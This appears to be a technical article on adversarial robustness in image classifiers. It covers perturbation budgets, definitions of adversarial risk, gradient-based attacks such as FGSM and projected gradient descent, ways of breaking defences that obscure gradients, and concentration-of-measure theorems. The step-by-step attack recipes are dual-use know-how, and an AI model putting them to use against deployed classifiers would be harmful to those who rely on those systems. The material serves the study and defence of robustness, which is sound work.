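# Search spaces and the theoretical limits of adversarial robustness in learned software

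## What does robustness mean for software that is learned?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Such systems, which include spam filters, image classifiers and language models, learn their behaviour from data. They accept far more inputs than anyone can test, and an attacker can search those inputs for ones that cause errors. Work published since 2013 has found that this search usually succeeds against neural networks, often with an altered input that a person cannot tell from the original. Theorists have studied whether this vulnerability is a defect of present systems or a limit on any learned system. Most of their work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and output one label from a fixed list.

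A written program can come with a specification, a statement of what counts as correct output for every input. For a sorting routine, the specification is just that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. This applies even to lists nobody has tried, so an engineer can check the program's output on any list and can sometimes prove that it is correct for all lists.

A classifier has no such sentence behind it. Its developers collect pictures with the right labels attached, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs on those examples match the labels. Away from the examples, nothing states what the output should be. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) illustrates the difficulty with a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and asks what its specification would be. Nobody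 can write down in pixel values what makes a picture a picture of a person. (If someone could, there would be little reason to use learning.)

Some learned software does have a partial specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. It takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft and outputs one of five advisories, and its engineers wrote nine properties that it must satisfy. One of them forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing. The engineers could write such properties because the five inputs have physical meanings, but nine properties still fall well short of a full specification.

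For images, developers can state a weaker requirement, that a small change to the input should make only a small change to the output. This requires no definition of a person or a cat. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as a formal condition on the network around a given point. They observe that data alone cannot teach this condition, because it covers every nearby input and the data set contains almost none of them.

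### A picture as a point in space

Much of the field's evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32×32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of n = 3,072 numbers. The file stores each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, which makes the image a vector x, a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. This cube is the input space, and it contains 256^3,072 storable images, or about 10^7,398.

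A classifier f assigns a label to every point in the cube, including the vast majority that look like television static. It typically computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie and the label switches.

Two measures of the size of a change are standard. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. With ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, each of the 3,072 values may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, all at once. If every value is at least 8 steps from both ends of the scale, the budget allows 17^3,072 storable versions of the image, about 10^3,780.

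Moving all the values by the full 8 steps gives a change of ℓ2 length (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, gives the usual ℓ2 budget for these images as 0.5. That budget allows a shift of about 2.3 steps in every value, or of 127 steps in only one value. The second change far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, so robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in the other.

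The figure of 8/255 is a convention. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a principled argument for a smaller one. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the scale, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. Larger budgets rest on the judgement that the true label survives the change, and Croce and colleagues say that thresholds in the literature are chosen with this aim. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly. The budget does have an upper limit, because an attacker who can move every value by more than half the scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than guessing.

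A budget is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the results here assume the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the complete network, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

### The discovery, and the gap between average and worst case

Attacks on learned software are older than deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by editing the messages. The attack published in 2013 was new in how little it had to change the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x and a wrong label, and searched for the change r of smallest ℓ2 length that would make the network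 output that label for x + r. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They named these images adversarial examples.

They also tested random noise on one of their small networks for reading handwritten digits, which misread 1.64% of unaltered test digits. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, enough to make the digits look dirty, it misread 5%. It misread all of them after deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, about a fifth as large.

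Robustness can be measured on average or in the worst case. An average-case test measures how often the system fails under noise, blur or fog that no attacker has chosen. A worst-case test counts an image as a failure if the system fails on any of its 10^3,780 permitted versions. A system can perform very well on average but very badly in the worst case, because the versions that cause failures may be far too rare for random sampling to find.

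A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. They also showed how to compute one in a single step from the network's gradient (the direction in which its error grows fastest), which made it practical to find failures by the thousand.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Theorems about robustness bound the adversarial risk. This is the probability that an input x, drawn at random from the data distribution, has some neighbour x′ within ε on which the system fails:

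Risk(ε) = Pr over x [ there exists x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε such that f fails at x′ ]

What robustness means depends on how "fails" is defined. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three incompatible meanings in use, which differ in what they compare the new output f(x′) with. We write c(x) for the true label of x.

| Definition | f fails at x′ when | If f is perfect (f = c everywhere) |
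|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the output differs from the output on the original | adversarial examples can exist |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the output is wrong for the new input | none exist |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the output differs from the original's true label | adversarial examples can exist |

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin's *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* gives an example in which these definitions disagree. The inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points in the northern hemisphere belong to class A and points in the southern hemisphere to class B. The classifier applies this rule, so it never makes a mistake. Moving a point from just north of the equator to just south of it changes the output from A to B. This is a failure under the prediction-change definition, and also under the corrupted-instance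 definition, because the original point's true label was A. It is not a failure under the error-region definition, because the new point is in class B.

This is common in high dimension. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and when n is large a random point nearly always lies close to the equator. Bastounis and colleagues derive a bound showing that, for n = 3,072, at least 98% of points lie within 0.14 of it. So at ε = 0.14, the same flawless classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 98% under two of the definitions and exactly zero under the error-region definition.

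The discrepancy can also run the other way and make a bad classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues analyze rules that output yes only if certain switches in a row of on/off switches are all on. Suppose the correct answer depends on 7 switches, and the learned rule requires those 7 plus 13 irrelevant ones. On random settings, the rule is wrong less than 1% of the time. An attacker who wants to change its output must flip 10 switches on average, so it seems hard to attack. But an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can turn on the 7 relevant switches, which takes 3.5 flips on average because about half are already on. The correct answer is then yes, but the rule still outputs no.

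Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for theory because it is the only one that guarantees the system has made a mistake. The three definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original inputs and no change within the budget alters the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small budgets. Experimenters mostly use the corrupted-instance definition because they have labels only for the original inputs. Theorems require more care because their scope depends on the definition. An error-region theorem can show vulnerability only in a classifier that already makes some errors. A theorem using either of the other definitions can cover perfect classifiers, but some of the "adversarial examples"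 it guarantees may be inputs whose correct label has changed.

### Training and measuring against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss L, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

minimise over weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

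Here y is the correct label and δ the change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change to this picture for the current weights. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two. Each step runs an attack on a batch of training pictures, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. The next step needs fresh attacks because the old ones were tailored to the previous weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that this adjustment moves the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the procedure still reduced the loss steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

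If the true inner maximum were close to zero for every input, no permitted change could cause an error. But the attack used in training only approximates that maximum, and measurements of robustness have the same problem. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Experimenters estimate it by attacking the system, but an attack may fail only because it is too weak. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 that classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

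Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and sometimes a very loose one. Croce and colleagues re-examined a defence with a published figure of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, reduced it to 18.5%, and running one of the four from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the answer on a given picture. The true value lies between the two bounds, and computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size.

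### What complete robustness would require

Complete robustness means no failure on any allowed input. If failure means a change in prediction and the whole cube is allowed, this is impossible for any useful classifier. If the output never changed between any two points within 8/255 of each other, all pictures would receive the same label, including those of cats and trucks, because any picture can be turned into any other in 32 such moves (32 × 8 = 256, and the scale has only 255 steps).

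A sensible requirement must let the classifier's output change somewhere. One way is to tolerate changes close to the decision boundary. The more common way is to apply the requirement only to inputs that the system will actually meet. No point within ε of such an input may produce a wrong answer, so the adversarial risk must be exactly zero. But "inputs that the system will actually meet" has no precise mathematical definition for photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the usual substitute is a small region around each training example, which leaves out every genuine photograph that is not near one. Even zero adversarial risk would cover only changes within the stated budget. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, since a rotation or a shift in colour can exceed the budget and still leave a picture that any person would label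 the same way.

Such a system could be out of reach for different reasons. There may be no classifier with zero adversarial risk for the task, or one may exist that no feasible amount of data or computation would find. A developer might also already have one but be unable to prove that its risk is zero. Proving that no such classifier exists would settle the matter, since there would be nothing to learn or verify. Proving that learning is infeasible would leave open whether a robust classifier exists, and proving that verification is infeasible would leave open whether the developer's classifier ever fails. These limits also call for different responses, because more data might overcome a limit on learning but not a limit on existence.

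Adversarial risk counts an input as vulnerable if a failing neighbour exists, but Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding that neighbour may be computationally infeasible for an attacker. In principle, a classifier could have a failure next to every input and still be safe in practice if nobody could find the failures.

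## Why can an attacker find a failure that testing misses?

A defender needs the system to be right on every input within the budget, so an attacker needs to find only one error. Errors can be too rare to find by guessing, but an attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which changes to an input push the network towards one. This calculation is far more efficient than guessing when inputs have many dimensions.

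### What random testing establishes

A budget of 8/255 lets each color value change by up to 8 steps, which permits about 10^3,780 versions of a single CIFAR-10 picture. A computer testing a billion versions per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26. Even if each value could only move exactly 8 steps up or down, there would still be 2^3,072 versions, or about 10^925. Nobody can test them all, but a mathematical proof can sometimes cover them all at once.

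A tester can instead draw N versions at random. If a share p of all versions fail, the chance that all N draws pass is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N (because ln 0.05 ≈ −3). So if the tester sees no failures, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For a million tests, that bound is about three in a million.

This guarantee about random noise holds in any dimension, but it barely limits the worst case. Three millionths of 10^3,780 versions is more than 10^3,774, so that many could fail even after a million clean tests. Running ten times as many tests lowers the exponent by only one. To bring the bound below one failing version, the tester would need more draws than there are versions.

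### The best attack on a linear score

The attacker's advantage is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which is where Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score s. It outputs class A if s is positive and class B if s is negative. An attacker who adds δᵢ to each value, with no δᵢ larger than ε in size, changes the score by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Each term is at most ε|wᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The attacker therefore needs to know only the sign of each weight to produce the largest possible increase, ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Reversing the sign of every δᵢ produces the largest decrease.

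Now suppose a tester moves every value by ε but chooses each sign by tossing a coin. The contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If all the weights have the same size m, the best attack shifts the score by εmn, while the standard deviation of the random shift is only εm√n. The ratio is √n, so for n = 3,072 the best attack shifts the score by about 55 standard deviations.

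Random signs would have to be right for three quarters of the 3,072 values to achieve even half of that shift. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits how often this can happen:

Pr[ shift ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −t² / (2ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²)) )

If t is half the best shift, the exponent is −n/8 = −384, and the probability is below 10^−166. The computer that has been running since the Big Bang would have less than one chance in 10^140 of having found such a shift.

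Equal weights are the most favourable case for an ℓ∞ attacker. If the weights follow a bell curve, the best attack shifts the output by about 44 standard deviations, and random signs achieve half that shift with probability below 10^−106. If only one weight is nonzero, the attacker has no advantage over random signs. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change has √n times the effect of a typical random one, whatever the weights are, because it points along the weight vector, whereas a random direction in high dimension is almost perpendicular to it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stress-testing a system with random changes is not sufficient.

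The shift flips the label only if it exceeds the original score's distance from zero. For example, a classifier with equal positive weights can separate bright pictures, with an average value of 0.75, from dark ones, with an average of 0.25. An attack at ε = 8/255 still shifts the score 55 times as far as random signs do, but it moves the average by only 0.03 and changes no labels. A linear classifier is vulnerable when its scores are small compared with ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the argument alone does not establish whether that is true for a given task.

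Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% after the best attack at ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people could still read them.

The cancellation also explains why training on noisy pictures gives so little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. Under a one-step attack, it misread 86.2% of test digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. A network trained on attacked digits misread 17.9%.

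### From linear scores to neural networks

A neural network is not linear, but close to any particular input it usually behaves as if it were. For a smooth function f, a small change δ has approximately the effect

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ · ∇f(x)

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of f with respect to each input value. The gradient takes the place of the weight vector w, and the rest of the calculation carries over.

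Many networks use the function ReLU, max(0, z), which is not smooth at zero. Each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the network computes an exactly linear function of the picture. A larger change to the picture switches some units, and the linear approximation holds only if those switches alter the gradient little. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold because designers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train.

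Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the linear recipe to the training loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, gives all 3,072 slopes in one backward pass through the network. An attacker without the weights can estimate the slopes from the outputs by changing one input value slightly at a time, which takes about 3,073 queries. Bastounis and colleagues mention that the attacker can also build a substitute network and attack that, since the same change often fools different networks.

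When the budget is large enough for the gradient to change along the way, several small steps work better than one big one. Mądry and colleagues made this version, projected gradient descent, their standard attack. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
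3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value has moved more than ε from the original, or has left the valid range, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Return to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the loss stops rising.

When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Seven steps could change a pixel value by 14/255, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. The attack requires seven forward and backward passes per picture.

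Such a climb can end at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss, even though a worse failure exists elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. But the loss at these maxima was nearly the same, with no outliers, so a single run on those networks found almost as high a loss as the best of 100,000.

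They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture applied only to the networks they studied. For the defence that Croce and colleagues re-examined, however, 30 restarts more than halved the measured robust accuracy.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

Local linearity is an empirical claim about trained networks, but theorists have proved it for networks with random weights. The networks in these proofs take an input x with n values and output one number, whose sign is the predicted class.

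The intuition comes from a linear classifier, where a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any fixed input x. The score w·x is then typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n in size, where n is the number of input dimensions. A step of length r along w changes the score by r‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√n is enough to flip its sign. For n = 3,072, that step is 1.8% of the input's length. For an image whose values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, its ℓ2 length is 0.5, the usual limit on ℓ2 perturbations for CIFAR-10.

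Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the same distance suffices, up to constants and logarithmic factors, in ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. When the input x is scaled to length √n, the output is, with high probability, no larger than about √(ln n). Within a distance of that order from x, only a few of the clearly active units can switch off, and the rest keep the gradient's length above a fixed constant there. An attacker who follows the gradient for a constant multiple of √(ln n) therefore pushes the output through zero.

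The theorem holds for any fixed non-zero input, so it also holds for most inputs from any data distribution. Daniely and Schacham stress that this is true even for tasks on which some other classifier is robust. The vulnerability here comes from the network, whereas in theorems based on concentration of measure it comes from the data distribution.

Their proof excluded networks with wide layers. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) covered two-layer ReLU networks with more hidden units than input values, provided the number of units is not close to exponential in n. They also showed that a single gradient step is enough. With the input again scaled to length √n, the output and the length of the gradient are both of roughly constant size. The gradient barely changes over any distance much smaller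 than √n, so a straight step of constant length takes the output across zero. For ReLU networks, one fixed direction works for nearly every input, so the attacker does not need the gradient at x. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to activation functions beyond ReLU and smooth ones.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They also proved that the result requires some limit on depth. When the number of layers grows as a power of n, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function. The network is robust because there are no changes of label for an attacker to find, but it is also useless because its output barely depends on its input.

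These theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and the sizes they require can be far beyond those of any real network. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, that is more than 10^200 units for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. Experiments suggest that the same behaviour appears at much smaller sizes. When Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the network's output for every sample once both the input dimension and the width exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at somewhat larger sizes.

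The more serious gap is between random and trained weights. Training aligns the weights with the data, which can raise the scores well above the ‖w‖‖x‖/√n of the random case. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear for the same reason. Daniely and Schacham trained networks to separate even digits from odd ones, with inputs scaled to length 28, and for most digits gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) gives a theoretical result for trained networks when the data occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Standard training leaves large gradients in the directions that the data never use, which an attacker can exploit. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones, reduces the problem.

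### Defences that hid the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient contains no useful information. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classification. The output then stays constant under tiny changes and jumps at the rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, raises the measured robust accuracy even though the failing inputs still exist.

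It can also happen by accident. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of altered pictures those attacks produce, but had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on a design that made the network's gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways this happened and built an attack for each.

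| Kind of gradient | What the defence does | How the attack gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding | Run the real defence forwards, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Stochastic | Randomises the input or the network on every run | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing | Passes the input through a long chain of repeated computations | Rewrite the input in other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

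The first of these attacks can be very simple when a defence cleans up the picture before classifying it. The cleaned picture is close to the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough when the attack takes many steps.

Six of the seven defences, evaluated on their own, fell to a robust accuracy of 9% or less, and the seventh fell to 55%. The nine defences also included Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which does not depend on hiding the gradient and kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

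Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each is a sign that the attack is missing failures within its reach. The absence of these signs proves little, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and argue that it cannot support a conclusive verdict.

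The asymmetry between attacker and defender therefore applies to methods of attack as well as inputs. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its designer must show that no attack can succeed. The designer's own tests are weak evidence because they include only the attacks the designer thought of.

The record after 2018 supports this. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them by adapting the attack. In one review, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that later analysis found over thirty published defences ineffective, while *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number at over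 fifty.

Evaluation of image classifiers has improved since then. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes how researchers exposed broken evaluations in 2018, began to require attacks adapted to the defence in 2020, and later adopted standard sets of attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* credits public leaderboards and shared attack code with making results reliable and comparable. Part of that reliability came from the leaderboards excluding defences whose randomness or non-differentiable steps made them hard to evaluate. Testing such a defence still requires an attack designed for it.

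The two papers differ on whether language models will follow the same course. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* doubted in 2025 that outside researchers would break defences at the same rate, because attacks on large models need so much computation that few people have the means or the incentive to check. A year later, *0%, 45%, or 99%* reported that the same correction had begun for language-model defences.

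## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

In 2018, several groups of theorists proved that for some kinds of data, every classifier has failures close to nearly all of its inputs. Their proofs rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that holds a fixed share of the probability. If a classifier errs on 1% of the inputs from such a space, almost every other input has one of those errors nearby. The theorems cover different kinds of data and use different definitions of failure, but they share much the same argument, which is easiest to follow on a sphere.

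### Why a small region of errors is close to everything

In the earlier example of the two hemispheres, nearly every random point lay close to the equator, and how close depends on the dimension. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with any point chosen as the pole, the slice at height h above the plane through the equator is a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − h²). Its size is proportional to that radius to the power n − 2. For n = 3,072 and h = 0.1, the slice's radius is still 99.5% of the equator's, but its size is 0.995 to the power 3,070, or about two ten-millionths, of the equator's, so almost none of the surface is that far up.

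In n dimensions, the amount of surface at height h falls off roughly as exp(−nh²/2), a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. About two thirds of all points lie within 1/√n of the equator and 95% within 2/√n, which is 0.036 for n = 3,072. The same band on a globe holds 3.6% of the surface. Because the choice of pole was arbitrary, a random point is probably this close to any given equator.

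Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around the pole that holds 1% of the sphere's surface. On a globe, this cap reaches only about 11° from the pole, so most points are far from it. In high dimension, the heights of points on a sphere of radius 1 roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins at a height of about 2.33/√n. That height is 0.10 for n = 500 and 0.04 for n = 3,072. At n = 3,072, the edge of the cap is less than 3° from the equator. A typical point is near the equator, so it has to move only about that far to reach an error.

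Errors need not form a cap, but every other shape is worse for the defender. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which Paul Lévy proved. Of all regions that hold a given share of the surface, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. The inequality therefore gives the best robustness that any classifier with a given error rate could have, and *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses it as a yardstick for a defence. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a bound on the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error:

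d ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is how many standard deviations above the mean the top share μ of a bell curve begins. The bound shrinks as the dimension grows, and it rises very slowly as the classifier improves. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the bound, and reducing it to one in a trillion only triples it.

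How bad this is depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose images the size of CIFAR-10's were spread evenly over a sphere, with pixel values whose root-mean-square is 0.5. The sphere's radius would be 27.7, and a cap of misclassified images covering 1% of the sphere would be about 1.16 away from a typical image. That distance is small compared with the radius, but it is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A budget of 0.5 brings only about 9% of the sphere within reach of the cap, so the theorem would still permit a robust accuracy of 91%.

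### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial task in 500 dimensions. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. The 3/N rule for random testing puts its error rate on the inner sphere below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

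They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere. The correct label therefore never changed, so any change in the predicted label was a mistake. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points there was 1.25 apart. By the formula above, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.22 for a network that errs on 3 points in 10 million.

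The match held across many networks. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, using anything from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured error rate and distance at several stages of training. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum, both for a network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters and for a much simpler one. On this task, then, these networks were already about as robust as their error rates allowed, and the only way to make them much more robust was to lower those rates.

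It is possible to err on no point at all, and then the theorem has no force. The simplest network in the experiment squares its hidden values, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z is the input after a rotation. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than 60% of its coefficients were outside the permitted range.

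The network could be so accurate because each squared coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is about 1/500. The network's weighted sum of these squares is therefore close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker can shift the point towards coordinates whose coefficients are all too large, so the errors no longer cancel. Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss continued to fall, but the worst-case loss rose and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

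The two-sphere task is therefore hard for standard training, but not impossible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect on this task, even under attack.

### From the sphere to the cube

Pictures lie in the unit cube and not on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the cube that also covers classifiers with no errors. Suppose a classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube's volume, which must be true of every class except possibly one. Suppose also that the density of the class is nowhere more than U times that of an even spread over the whole cube. Then a random point of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

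1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published formula has 2π in place of π in the exponent, because the proof drops a factor of ½ in a standard bound on the tail of the bell curve. The version here is the one that their isoperimetric inequality supports.)

The proof uses a geometric fact about the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in n dimensions, which is that the region that expands most slowly is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. To carry this over to the cube, Shafahi and colleagues replace each Gaussian coordinate z with Φ(z), the share of the bell curve below z, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, so this step shrinks every distance to 0.4 of its length or less, and sets that are close together in the Gaussian space are even closer in the cube.

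The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube. By the inequality, the points further than ε from all of them have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only points in this region can be safe. Since the class's density is at most U, a point drawn from the class is safe with probability at most U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1.5, the probability is over 99.99%, and n does not appear in the formula. In a picture with 3,072 values, a change of length 1.5 has a root-mean-square size of about 7/255 per value. In a picture of 224×224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the root-mean-square size is about 1/255.

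U = 1 is a degenerate case, though. The class then covers the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns it at most half of the cube misclassifies at least half of the class's points without any attack. U = 2 is more informative, because two classes can then each fill half of the cube, so a perfect classifier exists. At least 99.98% of the points in each class still have an adversarial example within a distance of 1.5. But as with the two hemispheres, each of these examples lies in the other half, where the new output is correct. These examples count as failures only because the theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition.

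The guarantee can remain useful when U is fairly large, but not when the density grows exponentially with dimension. At U = 10 billion, a distance of 3 still covers more than 99.9% of the class. But if a class fills a smaller cube with sides of ½, then U is 2^3,072 for pictures of 3,072 values, and the formula guarantees nothing unless ε exceeds 26, which is nearly half the whole cube's diagonal of 55.

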